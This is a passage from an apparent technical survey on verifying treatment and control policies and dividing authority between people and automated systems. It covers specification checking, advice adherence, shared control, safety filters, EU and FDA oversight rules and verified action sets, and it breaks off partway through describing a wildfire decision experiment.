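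They first surveyed 41 engineers, all with some knowledge of formal methods. Twenty-nine thought that formal verification would definitely or very probably make systems safer. But 24 of the 30 who gave an opinion found it hard, to some degree, to check whether the requirements for a system's parts are consistent with those for the whole. One safety engineer said that writing correct specifications was even harder, and that making a flawed specification consistent has no benefit.

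Thirteen of the engineers then took part in an experiment. After an introductory video, they studied a model checker's raw output for an airbag system with inconsistent requirements. They tried to identify the faulty components and requirements, explain the fault and suggest a repair, and they rated how much the output helped. After a video about the explanation method, they did the same for an electric power steering system, this time with explained output. The explanation restated the formulas in near-English, identified the faulty components and highlighted the conflicting parts of the requirements. It also marked the steps where the run went wrong and showed what should have happened there. Most participants said they understood the explained version better and faster.

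This is weak evidence that the explanation caused the improvement. There was no control group, and everyone saw the raw output first, so practice alone could have made the second task easier. The two tasks also used different systems, and power steering may have been the easier case. The rating questions changed too. Before the explanation, participants rated whether the output let them understand the inconsistencies, and afterwards whether the new approach let them understand inconsistencies *better*. Kaleeswaran and colleagues acknowledge the design's weaknesses and say they chose it because few engineers at the company had the necessary background. They had registered the plan in advance, which at least rules out changing the design to suit the results.

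The participants were also engineers reading about engineered components. No part of these systems had been proved safe, since the model checker had found faults in the requirements. A doctor checking a treatment policy would have less experience with formal notation, but the same elements of the explanation still apply. For the kidney rule, an explained counterexample would include the rule's name, a day-by-day list of doses with the second one marked, and a note that a check should have come before that dose.

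### Learning a rule from cases that divide the candidates

Showing doctors random courses of treatment would waste most of their time, because two candidate formulas may agree on nearly all of them. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) presents a method that chooses each sequence of events so that two of the remaining candidates disagree about it. The person judges one sequence at a time as acceptable or unacceptable, without seeing a formula or having to compare two examples.

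For the kidney rule, the method could work as follows. The current candidate is G(B → F check), and a rival requires a check after each dose, before any further B. The software looks for a short course on which they disagree and finds one with a dose and a check at the same moment, which only the current candidate permits. The doctor rejects this course, so the software discards every formula that allows it, including the current candidate. Another candidate requires a later check but accepts one check for several doses, so it disagrees with the rival on the course B, B, check. The doctor rejects this course too, which leaves the rival.

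Roy and Huang's own example has the same structure, with a robot that must deliver each object before it picks up the next. Given the user's hint that a delivery should follow every pickup, their program found the intended formula after 16 judgements, compared with 20 without the hint.

Each answer contradicts at least one of the two formulas being compared, so every question removes at least one candidate. If two formulas agree on every possible sequence, they mean the same thing, and the software drops one without asking. With N candidates that differ in meaning, the process ends after at most N − 1 questions. In practice it needs far fewer, since one answer often removes thousands of formulas. Roy and Huang tested 36 target formulas with up to 5.1 million candidates. When the program compared all the candidates, it found the target, or an equivalent formula, in all 180 runs. It needed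 an average of 16.2 judgements for unrestricted sequences and 12.5 in simulated environments, including ten initial examples in each case.

A shortcut that compared only three rivals per round often stopped too early. To detect this, Roy and Huang tested the resulting formulas on random sequences. If a formula passes P random tests, its error rate is at most ln(1/δ)/P with confidence 1 − δ, so 60 passed tests support an error rate below about 5% with 95% confidence. In the simulated environments, 60 random tests exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas, because the cases that would have revealed the mistake rarely came up. A hospital that checked its kidney rule against a random sample of patient records could easily miss a rare but dangerous course in the same way.

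No people took part in the experiments, which is the main weakness of the evidence. A program that already knew the correct formula answered every question without error, and Roy and Huang leave a study with human users and unreliable answers to future work. A single wrong answer permanently removes the intended formula. If a doctor judged each case correctly with probability 0.95, and the errors were independent, the probability of 16 correct answers in a row would be 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44. Using incorrect hints to exclude formulas also reduced the success rate, to between 54% and 74%, but using them only to reorder the comparisons did no harm.

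The method also works only within a given vocabulary and up to a limited formula size. If the model does not record kidney function, no case the doctor judges can include it. The omissions described in the previous section therefore have to be identified in conversation, before the software starts generating cases.

### What "verified" conveys to people who did not check

Most people who rely on a verified policy will not have helped check its specification. They will see a label or hear that someone has proved the system correct. Carreira, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) studied how people without technical training respond to such claims in *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?* They studied password managers, not AI policies, so the results can only suggest how patients or doctors might react.

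The study began with 15 interviews. Ten participants used a version of a password manager that displayed a green icon next to certain features to show that they were formally verified. None of the features actually were, and a notice said that some verified features were not fully implemented. When asked what the icon meant, five participants mentioned formal verification and the other five said something about security. Six correctly said that the password generator and the storage were marked as verified, but three believed that the whole program was verified, one of them because the icon appeared in several places.

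In the main survey, 200 people rated factors that might make them more willing to use a password manager. Carreira and colleagues avoided the term "formally verified" and described the product as "mathematically correct", with features as trustworthy as a mathematical proof. This description appealed to 86.5% of participants, about the same as the 87% for ease of use. Certification by the "Password Manager Security Group", which Carreira and colleagues had invented, appealed to 76.5%. Most differences between individual factors were not statistically significant.

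Every factor on the survey's list sounded attractive, so the results show that people like the idea of proof, but not that they understand it or would act differently because of it. Participants did not see the word "verified", so the survey also provides little evidence about the effect of the word itself. Their explanations are more informative. One wrote that "mathematics doesn't lie", and more than half of those who valued the feature mentioned security, although a proof that generated passwords have the right length does not stop anyone from stealing them.

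A patient who hears that treatment B is "mathematically proved" could make the same mistake, taking a statement about survival in a six-state model as a promise about their own recovery. Carreira, Mendes and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Usable Security to Improve the Impact of Formal Verification*, had already warned developers not to overstate formal guarantees and to make clear that verified products can still be vulnerable. For a treatment policy, this means stating which property was verified each time the word "verified" appears. A label such as "verified to keep survival at or above 80% in our model" takes up more space on a screen, but it gives readers a specific claim they can question.

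### A checking procedure

The table sets out a procedure that fits these results, in which software works out what each formula permits and people judge concrete cases. At about 16 cases per rule, a specification with 12 rules would require almost 200 judgements from each participating doctor, so it makes sense to start with the rules whose failure would do the most harm.

| Step | Tested on people? |
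|---|---|
| 1. Doctors describe acceptable and unacceptable courses of treatment before they see a formula, and specialists check that the model records everything the doctors mention. | Partly. Demonstrations worked better than written specifications for arranging objects. |
| 2. Specialists write several formulas wherever the doctors' wording allows more than one reading. | No. |
| 3. Software removes formulas that no course can satisfy and finds courses on which the others disagree. | Not needed, since no human judgement is involved. |
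| 4. Several doctors judge these courses separately. Some courses appear twice, to catch slips. | No. Roy and Huang used a simulated teacher and did not repeat cases. |
| 5. Doctors judge the shortest courses that violate the chosen formula, with the violation marked and explained. | Partly. Raters judged such sequences for driving rules in *NeuroSTAR*, and Bosch engineers preferred explained output, in a study without a control group. |
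| 6. Doctors search the courses that the formula permits for any they would reject. Specialists mix in formulas with known faults and count how many the doctors catch. | No. Siu and colleagues showed that people miss such faults when they have only the specification, and proposed adding example runs. |
| 7. Doctors settle the survival threshold separately, as a number of deaths per hundred patients. | Not in any of these studies. |
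| 8. Someone who took no part reads the final statement of the guarantee and explains in their own words what it covers and what it leaves out. | Partly. Carreira and colleagues used similar questions to uncover misunderstandings, but did not test a corrected statement. |

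## Dividing authority between the person and the policy

A hospital that trusts its certificate still has to decide who makes the final decision for each patient. In the treatment example, the certificate of 0.85 covers only patients who receive A, and a doctor may have a good reason to give something else. The hospital can let doctors do this, restrict their choice or take the decision away from them.

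### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | In the treatment example | What the doctor needs | What remains of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that may be ignored | The screen recommends A, and the doctor may order anything. | Time to weigh the advice, facts about the patient that the model lacks, and the skill to tell when another treatment is better | 0.85 for patients who get A. For the others, only what the model shows about the treatment they get |
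| Choice within a fixed set | The doctor picks A or B. | Time to compare the two, information on how they differ, and the skill to choose between acceptable treatments | At least 0.82, whichever the doctor picks |
| Human action corrected by a shield | The doctor orders a treatment, and the software replaces C with A or B. | No extra time before acting, a clear notice of any change, and ordinary skill at the task | At least 0.82, as long as nobody can switch the shield off |
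| Automatic action with a human veto | The software orders A in ten minutes unless the doctor stops it. | Enough free attention to notice in time, a reason to doubt A, and the skill to choose a replacement | 0.85 without a veto. After one, only what the model shows about the replacement |
| Full automation | The software orders A. | Nothing at the bedside. Other staff need the time, data and skill to check the model and monitor results | 0.85 for everyone, within the model |

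The fixed set and the shield give the same number, but a doctor using the set knows before deciding that C is excluded, while a doctor using the shield finds out after ordering it. Correction after the fact suits driving, where nobody has time to read a list of options. On a ward it could give a patient a drug no doctor chose, so a hospital would probably want the software to block C and prompt the doctor for another order.

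Doctors also need to be able to choose an option outside the fixed set, because a patient may be allergic to both A and B, and the six-state model does not record allergies. In those cases the set is again only advice, and the guarantee for the ward depends on how often doctors go outside it. An experiment with simulated wildfires, described in the next section, tested fixed sets on people.

The veto requires the most attention from the doctor, because silence counts as consent. A doctor busy with another patient approves A without looking at it. After a veto, the patient still needs a treatment. If the software gives B after every veto, these patients keep a worst-case value of 0.82. If it stops instead, they have no guarantee, because the model has no action for leaving a patient untreated.

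Under full automation, the whole proof still applies, but nobody is there to account for what it leaves out, such as a patient's dread of dialysis.

### What departures from the advice cost

Suppose the hospital chooses advice, and doctors give C instead of A to a share q of the patients. The average worst case is then

(1 − q) · 0.85 + q · 0.76 = 0.85 − 0.09q

If doctors replace A with C for one patient in ten, the average drops from 0.85 to 0.841. It reaches the threshold of 0.80 at q = 0.05/0.09, so doctors could make this change in about 56% of cases before the average failed the specification. If they gave B instead of A, the average would be 0.85 − 0.03q and would stay above 0.80 even if they did so for every patient.

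But every patient who receives C has a worst-case survival probability of 0.76, which is below the threshold whatever the value of q. A hospital with a few such departures can still claim that its patients' average survival probability is at least 0.80, but it can no longer claim this for each patient.

The formula also assumes that the choice of who gets C is independent of how well patients would do. This assumption matters a good deal when the ranges in the model describe averages over patients who look alike in the records, as they usually do. It would not matter if the ranges held for every individual patient.

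Suppose half the patients are mildly ill and half severely ill, and both groups have the same chance of immediate recovery under each treatment. Later survival is 0.90 for the mildly ill and 0.60 for the severely ill after A, and 0.35 and 0.05 after C. The averages, 0.75 for A and 0.20 for C, are the lower ends of the ranges in the model. If doctors give C to all the mildly ill and A to all the severely ill, survival is 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.35 = 0.805 for the mildly ill and 0.4 + 0.6 · 0.60 = 0.76 for the severely ill. Overall survival is then about 0.78, below the threshold, although the formula gives 0.805 for q = 0.5. If doctors do the opposite, overall survival is about 0.83. Doctors hardly ever choose patients at random, so the hospital would have to know who receives C before relying on the formula.

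### When the best decisions make bad advice

The formula treats each patient as a single decision. In a longer course of treatment, a departure on one day can also change the value of advice that the doctor followed earlier. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model this with a person who has a habitual policy and receives recommendations from an algorithm. In each state the person follows the recommendation with probability θ, called the adherence level, and otherwise acts from habit. The policy that takes effect is a mixture:

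π_effective = θ · π_advice + (1 − θ) · π_habit

With A as the advice, C as the habit and θ = 1 − q, this gives the calculation above. But over several steps, the best policy to carry out may not be the best one to recommend.

To see why, suppose there is another treatment, E, which requires a second drug the next day. Survival is 0.95 with the second drug and 0.50 without it. A needs no follow-up and gives 0.85. Doctors habitually choose A and do not give the second drug. If they followed all advice, the hospital should recommend E and then the second drug. But if they follow each recommendation with probability 0.7, the result is

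0.7 · (0.7 · 0.95 + 0.3 · 0.50) + 0.3 · 0.85 ≈ 0.83

This is worse than the 0.85 they would have got by ignoring the advice. For these doctors, A is the better recommendation, although E is the better treatment when given properly. Recommending E helps only if θ is above about 0.78.

Occasional departures can be enough to cause this. Suppose E needed ten daily follow-ups and missing any of them reduced survival to 0.50. Doctors who followed each recommendation with probability 0.95 would complete all ten about 60% of the time, and average survival would be about 0.77. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that even rare departures can make the outcome arbitrarily worse than both the algorithm's policy and the habitual one. They also give examples in which the mixture does better than either.

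The harm comes from mixing the two policies within one course of treatment. If each doctor followed either all of the advice or none of it, the average value would be θ times the value of the advice plus (1 − θ) times the value of the habit. The policy that makes the best decisions would then also be the best one to recommend.

Finding the best advice for a known θ is not much harder than solving an ordinary MDP. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet convert the problem into one and prove that some fixed recommendation for each state is optimal. The best advice changes only at particular values of θ, such as 0.78 in the example. Once θ and the habit are fixed, the mixture is itself a policy, so a model checker could in principle verify it instead of the advice. The certificate would then include how often doctors have to follow the advice for the guarantee to hold.

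Someone would still have to estimate θ, and people do not depart from advice at random. In a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha, which Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe, merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode a data-driven tool 71.24% of the time, and profitability fell by 5.77%. Yet overrides raised profits for products whose sales were growing, where the tool had little history to learn from. A single θ for all states would not capture this difference. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet discuss extensions in which adherence varies with the state and the action, or is uncertain. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) likewise lets a person's response depend on the recommendation and the situation.

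Adherence may also change because of the advice itself. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) models patients whose willingness to follow daily recommendations falls when these are too burdensome and can rise when they succeed. A planner may then do better to ask less of a patient today. Even if doctors follow every recommendation, patients may not. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), on hepatitis C treatment for people who also have HIV, warns that treatment rules that assume perfect adherence may assign the wrong drugs, and it instead uses the adherence predicted for each treatment. The problem also occurs in aviation, where airline pilots do not always follow collision-avoidance advisories.

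One can reasonably object to recommending A when E is better, because a doctor who would have given both drugs loses the chance to save ten more patients in every hundred and does not learn that the option existed. The hospital could instead explain that E is worth starting only if someone gives the second drug, or recommend the two as one order. Adjusted advice makes more sense where these alternatives have failed, or where its recipients have no time to discuss it.

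### Blending a user's commands with the policy's

With advice, the person determines how much weight the policy gets. In shared control, a designer sets the weight beforehand. Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016), in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, studied this for a simulated wheelchair that had to reach an exit without hitting a robotic vacuum cleaner. In each state s, the probability of a move α is

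P_blended(s, α) = b(s) · P_user(s, α) + (1 − b(s)) · P_policy(s, α)

If the user would go up with probability 0.8 and the policy with probability 0.1, then with b set to 0.5 the wheelchair goes up with probability 0.45. A computer then picks the move at random according to the combined probabilities. The weight b can differ between states, and Jansen and colleagues made it small where the user was likely to crash.

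The specification required the wheelchair to reach the exit safely with probability at least 0.70. In a model with 2,304 states, one participant's own steering achieved 0.546 and the policy alone achieved 0.906. Blending the two achieved 0.747, which meets the specification and leaves the user some influence. The blend still fails about a quarter of the time, so the figures demonstrate the method, but a wheelchair with this failure rate would not be safe to use.

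The proof relies on a model of the user's behavior. To build it, five participants steered the wheelchair in a simulation, and an algorithm inferred from their commands how likely each was to make each move in each state. The guarantee holds if the user keeps behaving this way. Jansen and colleagues calculate that 265 commands are enough to estimate a user's probability of success to within 0.1, with 99% confidence. That error is larger than the 0.047 by which the blend cleared the requirement, although blending reduces the effect of errors in the user model. When one of the participants drove with assistance, the blend mostly corrected deliberately bad choices.

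Giving the user too much weight can make the guarantee impossible to meet. In a smaller example, Jansen and colleagues modelled a user who chose at random between the available actions. They could keep the probability of a bad outcome within the required limit of 0.21 only if the user's weight was no more than 0.582.

*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) reports a less intrusive solution for the wheelchair. It met the same requirement while changing the probability of any move by at most 0.03, compared with 0.15 for the earlier method. In a simulated drone patrol, altering the modelled operator's choices by up to 0.1 changed the solution by as much as 0.17, so a policy that suits one operator may not suit another.

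Cubuktepe and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that their model assumes users do not adapt to the assistance. Someone who notices that the wheelchair steers around obstacles may well stop watching for them. The learned model would then describe a more careful person than the actual user, and the proof would no longer apply.

### Correcting a driver's commands

A safety filter checks each of the driver's commands and changes only those that would lead to danger. It does not need a model of the driver. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared two such filters in a realistic car-racing simulator.

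Both filters use a safety value for each possible action. Roughly, this is the closest the car will ever come to the edge of the track or to another car if the driver takes that action now and the car is then driven as safely as possible. A negative value means an accident is unavoidable after that action. The conventional "last-resort" filter leaves the driver alone until even the best action has a value of zero, then takes over completely.

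The human-centred filter intervenes earlier and more gently. It chooses the action closest to the driver's own command among those that satisfy

value of the action ≥ 0.7 · value of the best action

If the best action keeps the car at least 2 metres clear, the filter accepts any action that keeps it at least 1.4 metres clear. If the driver brakes too weakly for this, the filter adds just enough braking or steering. The safety margin can shrink by at most 30% from one moment to the next, so it cannot become negative.

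Oh and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the car safe if the values are exact. In the simulator, the values were approximations that a neural network learned from more than three weeks of simulated driving. Nobody verified the network, so the proof does not cover the filter that people used. The filter was not safe enough when it searched all possible actions with the learned values, so Oh and colleagues restricted the search to points on the line between the driver's command and that of a learned emergency policy. In practice, the filter therefore also blends two commands, with a new weight 30 times a second.

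The study had 83 participants, all unpaid volunteers from one university. Oh and colleagues gave 29 the human-centred filter, 29 the last-resort filter and 25 no filter, and balanced the groups for driving experience. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes in their assigned condition, then for five more without help. Before the middle session, the researchers told all participants that they might receive AI assistance. They counted accidents, measured how far the filter changed each command and how jerkily the car moved, and asked participants about confidence, control, smoothness and satisfaction.

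Drivers with the human-centred filter had almost no accidents, significantly fewer than drivers without a filter. They left the track less often, but the difference in collisions with the other car was not significant. The two filters did not differ significantly in accidents. The human-centred filter intervened more of the time than the last-resort filter (30.3% against 19.7%), but its average change to the driver's command was smaller (0.184 against 0.305 on the study's scale). Its drivers felt significantly more in control than those with the last-resort filter, and were more satisfied than both other groups.

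Oh and colleagues conclude that the human-centred filter does not reduce drivers' sense of control compared with having no filter. The evidence for this is weaker than for the comparison between filters. Unassisted drivers rated their control highest, and although the difference from the human-centred filter was not significant, groups of 29 and 25 are too small for that to show there was no difference.

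The final session tested for over-reliance on the filter. Unassisted drivers got faster each session, while both filter groups were fastest with the filter and slowed down again without it. These differences were not significant either, and twenty minutes of driving is a short time to form or lose a skill. Still, people who will sometimes have to act without the filter need to practice without it.

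A shield's safety guarantee can also depend on people whose actions the shield does not control. In *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021), the shield can override a robot car but not the human drivers who share the road with it. Protecting the robot against every conceivable human action would force it to keep an impractically large distance from other cars. The proof therefore assumes that drivers try to avoid accidents, allow for the possibility that the robot will brake gradually, and brake at a certain minimum rate when they cannot otherwise be sure of safety.

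The shielded robot never crashed with simulated drivers. Eighteen people then drove a car by keyboard while merging, crossing an intersection or meeting a robot that was turning left. Some of their runs with the shielded robot were unsafe, and it was somewhat less safe than a slower, unshielded robot that Inala and colleagues had designed to avoid collisions. They had made the shield as aggressive as possible while keeping it safe with the simulated drivers, and they say that more cautious settings, tuned to real drivers, could ensure safety. The participants were also told to compete for the right of way but to put safety first. The unsafe runs don't imply an error in the proof, because the theorem doesn't cover drivers who brake too late or too gently.

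### Legal requirements for oversight

The law limits which of these arrangements a hospital can choose. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
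- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

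These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set dates in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The December 2027 date is for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment. The August 2028 date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act as adopted in 2024 counts medical devices among these products if they need an outside conformity assessment, which would include most software that recommends treatments.

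A shield that doctors cannot override, or full automation that they cannot stop, would be hard to reconcile with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. A system that only gives advice fits easily, as does one that offers a fixed set of actions but lets doctors choose something outside it. The certificate of a high-risk system will therefore usually depend in part on what people do with the system. The safe halt requirement also needs more thought in medicine than in a factory, because suddenly stopping a vasopressor can be dangerous. The hospital would have to specify what happens to the patient after a stop, and a model checker could verify that part too.

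In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on a similar question. Federal law exempts some decision-support software for health professionals if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when treating an individual patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains this condition in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. It recommends a plain-language description of the software's purpose, its intended patients, the data behind it, how the algorithm works and its validation results. The software should also point out missing or unusual data for the patient being treated. The FDA doubts that professionals can independently review a recommendation when they have to act urgently.

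Software that fails the condition is still legal, but the FDA regulates it as a device. The number of options shown also matters, because the exemption is meant for software that supports a professional's choice. Under the revised guidance, the FDA is also lenient toward software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. A screen that showed only A when B also met the specification would therefore have a weaker case than one that showed both.

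A certificate alone does not make independent review possible. A doctor who reads that A keeps survival at or above 0.85 knows what somebody proved, but also needs to see the ranges behind the result and judge whether they fit the patient. For the six-state example, a short table and a line of arithmetic would be enough. A neural network that chooses among 25 doses in 717 states, for patients with sepsis who may need treatment within the hour, would probably count as a device even if a model checker had verified it thoroughly.

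## Letting people choose within a verified set of actions

If the hospital lets doctors choose between A and B and blocks C, every patient is guaranteed a survival probability of at least 0.82, whichever the doctor picks. Giving everyone A would raise the guarantee to 0.85. The hospital gives up those three percentage points so that doctors can use what they know about the patient.

This knowledge can be worth more than three points. Suppose a doctor knows from a patient's history that later survival after B would be 0.95. B then gives 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.95 = 0.98, while A gives at most 0.91. Less exact knowledge can also settle the choice. B is better than A at its best if later survival after B is above 0.775, and worse than A at its worst if it is below 0.625. The doctor also needs to know how the patient would do after A only if later survival after B is between these values.

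The guarantee for each patient requires that the ranges hold for each patient. As with departures from advice, it can fail if the ranges hold only for averages over patients who look alike in the records. Suppose later survival is 0.95 after A and 0.25 after B for half the patients, and 0.55 after A and 0.85 after B for the other half. The averages are 0.75 for A and 0.55 for B, which are the lower ends of the ranges in the model. Overall survival is about 0.96 if doctors can tell the two groups apart and give each the better treatment, but about 0.72 if they consistently give each the worse one, even though they choose only actions from the verified set.

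### Why single steps are not enough

The idea of a policy that offers several actions comes from Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*. They argued that doctors would be unlikely to accept software that issues one command at a time and leaves them little room for their own judgement. They gave two reasons for offering a choice, that several actions may be almost equally good and that the data may be too sparse to show which is best. They addressed the first case and left the second for later research.

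To value such a policy, they assume that the user makes the worst permitted choice at every step. For a survival probability, the equation is

V(s) = min Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

where the minimum runs over the actions a that the set permits in state s. This is the model checker's equation from the first section, with the policy's single action replaced by the most harmful permitted one. Milani Fard and Pineau show that ordinary software can solve it. One removes the forbidden actions, reverses the sign of all rewards and asks for the best policy, which is then the behaviour of the most harmful user who stays within the rules.

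When treatment has several steps, checking each action separately can approve a set that violates the specification, although it is easier than checking the actions together. Suppose a patient receives a full or a half dose on each of two days. The chance of surviving the day is 0.95 with the full dose and 0.88 with the half dose, which has fewer side effects. The specification again requires overall survival of at least 0.80. A half dose on one day and a full dose on the other pass, since 0.88 · 0.95 ≈ 0.84. Two half doses fail, since 0.88 · 0.88 ≈ 0.77. A set that offers the half dose on both days is therefore not verified, even though each half dose passes when checked separately.

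The hospital could offer the half dose on only the first day or only the second. It could also offer it on both days but forbid using it twice, in which case the model must record which dose was given first. The second day then becomes two states, one in which the doctor may choose either dose and one in which only the full dose is allowed.

### Computing the largest verified set

In the treatment example, anyone can find the set by comparing three numbers with 0.80. In larger models, permitting an action in one state lowers the value of every state that leads there, so a program has to choose all the permitted actions together. Huynh and colleagues express this choice as an optimization problem for interval MDPs, whereas earlier methods mostly assumed exact probabilities.

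The problem has two sorts of unknowns. For each state s and action a, y(s, a) is 1 if the set permits the action and 0 if it does not. For each state, x(s) is a lower bound on the worst-case probability of reaching the goal. The program maximizes the number of permitted actions, Σ y(s, a), under four constraints:

- Σ y(s, a) ≥ 1 for every state, so the user always has something to do.
- x(start) ≥ 0.80, which is the specification.
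- x(s) = 1 for every goal state.
- x(s) ≤ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) + M · (1 − y(s, a)) for every other state, every action and every extreme combination of probabilities in the ranges.

M is a large constant that switches off the last constraint for forbidden actions. With M = 1, the right-hand side for a forbidden action is at least 1, so the constraint has no effect because no probability exceeds 1. For a permitted action, the M term disappears and x(s) is at most the action's worst-case value.

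For a patient still ill after B, the extreme combinations give survival probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95. The first limits x for this patient to 0.55, so permitting B limits x on arrival to 0.82. Permitting A limits it to 0.85, and permitting C limits it to 0.76. Since x on arrival must be at least 0.80, the program has to forbid C, and the largest possible set is A and B. With a threshold of 0.86, the program would report that no set satisfies the constraints.

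"Died" leads only to itself, so the last constraint would allow it the value 1, the same loophole that the certificates in the first section had to close. Removing such traps from the model matters for safety, and Huynh and colleagues assume that software does this first.

They prove that the solution is a verified set and that no verified set permits more actions. They state the guarantee for users who always choose the same action in the same state, which no doctor does. This should not matter for a survival threshold, because the last constraint already accounts for the worst permitted action and the worst probabilities at every step, whatever happened before.

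The number of extreme combinations can grow exponentially with the number of possible next states. Huynh and colleagues therefore offer a second version, based on the duality of linear programs, that avoids listing them. It searches for a short argument that the worst case is no lower than x. After B, for example, the probability of death is at most 0.45, so the probability of survival is at least 0.55. For an aircraft collision-avoidance model with 640 states, the second version reduced the number of constraints from 2.8 million to about 60,000 and the time from 145 seconds to 4. The first version was usually faster for models in which each action has few possible outcomes.

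In the four test domains, the sets kept between 67% and almost 100% of the available actions in states that offered a choice. A single policy, which permits one action per state, keeps between 24% and 50%. These shares depend heavily on the specification, because more actions meet a lower threshold.

The verified set also depends on how precisely the probabilities are known. In a small example by Huynh and colleagues, a robot can reach its goal with one fast move or two medium ones, and each medium move is safer than the fast one. When every probability is uncertain by 0.1, only the fast move meets a threshold of 0.65, because the uncertainty applies to both moves on the medium route. When the uncertainty is 0.05, both routes meet the threshold. Similarly, C would join the set if better data showed that the probability of later survival after C is never below one third, since 0.7 + 0.3 ·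 ⅓ = 0.80.

The number of permitted actions is a crude measure of useful choice. Ten nearly identical doses count for more than two very different treatments, and in the two-day example the half dose counts the same on either day. Huynh and colleagues mention that each action can have its own weight. Doctors could supply these weights, for instance by saying that the half dose matters most on the first day. The tests by Huynh and colleagues weighted all actions equally and involved no people.

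### Near-optimal sets for clinicians

*Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) also computes a set of treatments for each state, but its motivation is that most learned treatment policies maximize only survival, which is easy to measure. Different doses may then score almost equally although one has worse side effects, and some patients would prefer a less invasive treatment with a similar chance of survival. The paper proposes showing doctors and patients all the treatments that are nearly as good as the best, so that they can weigh these other considerations themselves.

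"Nearly as good" means that the value of each state stays within a fraction ζ of the best possible value, even if the user always picks the worst treatment offered. The limit is a fraction rather than a fixed margin because the same loss matters more for the sickest patients. A drop of 0.05 removes about a twentieth of a 0.90 chance of survival, but a quarter of a 0.20 chance.

The simplest such set includes every action whose value is within ζ of the best, assuming everyone acts optimally afterwards. Tang and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee a final result within ζ of the best. In the two-day example with ζ = 0.08, the half dose is allowed on both days because each time it gives about 7% less than the full dose. A doctor who uses it twice ends up 14% below the best. If the treatment lasted ten days, a doctor who always gave half doses would achieve less than half the best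 possible survival.

Their own rule assumes that later choices will be the worst ones the set permits. In the example, it works backwards from the second day, where it allows both doses, and this lowers the value of that day from 0.95 to 0.88. The rule then keeps a full dose on the first day, because it is worth at least 0.95 · 0.88 ≈ 0.84, which is within 8% of the best value, but excludes a half dose, which is worth only 0.77.

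Tang and colleagues prove that this rule produces exactly one set for any model without loops or negative rewards. In models with loops, such a set may not exist, and in their tests the algorithm sometimes failed to converge when ζ was large or when distant rewards were weighted heavily.

They applied the method to the records of 20,940 sepsis patients, with 750 states and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. At ζ = 0.05, half of the states had more than one recommended treatment, and healthier patients had more options than sicker ones. Treatments with similar doses often appeared together, but the method also grouped very high doses of both drugs with giving neither. Tang and colleagues, one of whom is a critical care physician, suggest that some patients are so ill that they have similar outcomes either way. Another possible explanation is that the estimates for rare extreme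 doses are unreliable. The method allowed any treatment that doctors had used at least five times in that state, the same cutoff that produced implausibly high survival in ICU-Sepsis.

On a scale where survival scores 100 and death −100, Tang and colleagues estimated the value of the best single policy at about 92 and the sets at 84 or 90, depending on the estimation method. The doctors' actual treatment scored 73. The estimates for the sets assume that someone picks from them roughly at random. No doctor chose from them, so the study does not show what considering side effects or preferences would add. The proof also does not cover the sepsis model, because the model has negative rewards and patients can return to an earlier state.

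A near-optimal set can therefore lack a proof, as it does here. Even with a proof, it can violate the hospital's specification, because a treatment can be close to the best and still miss a fixed threshold. The table shows the results of applying four rules to the treatments' worst-case values, which are 0.85 for A, 0.82 for B and 0.76 for C.

| Rule | Lowest value admitted | Set | Is 0.80 guaranteed? |
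|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the specification | 0.80 | A, B | yes |
| Within 0.10 of the best worst case | 0.75 | A, B, C | no |
| Within 10% of the best worst case | 0.765 | A, B | yes, for these treatments |
| Within 2% of the best worst case | 0.833 | A | yes |

The third rule excludes C by only 0.005. For a fraction ζ to guarantee the specification in advance, (1 − ζ) · 0.85 must be at least 0.80, so ζ can be at most about 0.059. The rules also differ if the best treatment reaches only 0.70, because a near-optimal set would still offer it while the verified set would be empty. A hospital that wants treatments to be both verified and near-optimal could first compute the verified set and then drop the options far below the best.

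### The wildfire experiment

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested such sets in a large study of 1,600 people recruited online. Each participant played ten games of fighting a simulated forest fire. Participants earned £9 an hour, and the best-performing tenth received double.

The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, each healthy, burning or burnt. On every turn the player puts out one burning tile, and the remaining fires can then spread to healthy neighbouring tiles. The number of trees on a healthy tile indicates the probability, between 0.1 and 0.9, that each burning neighbour sets it on fire. For example, a tile with a probability of 0.5 and two burning neighbours catches fire with probability 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. A tile that the player doesn't put out burns for three turns. The game ends when no fire is left,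 and the score is the number of healthy tiles.

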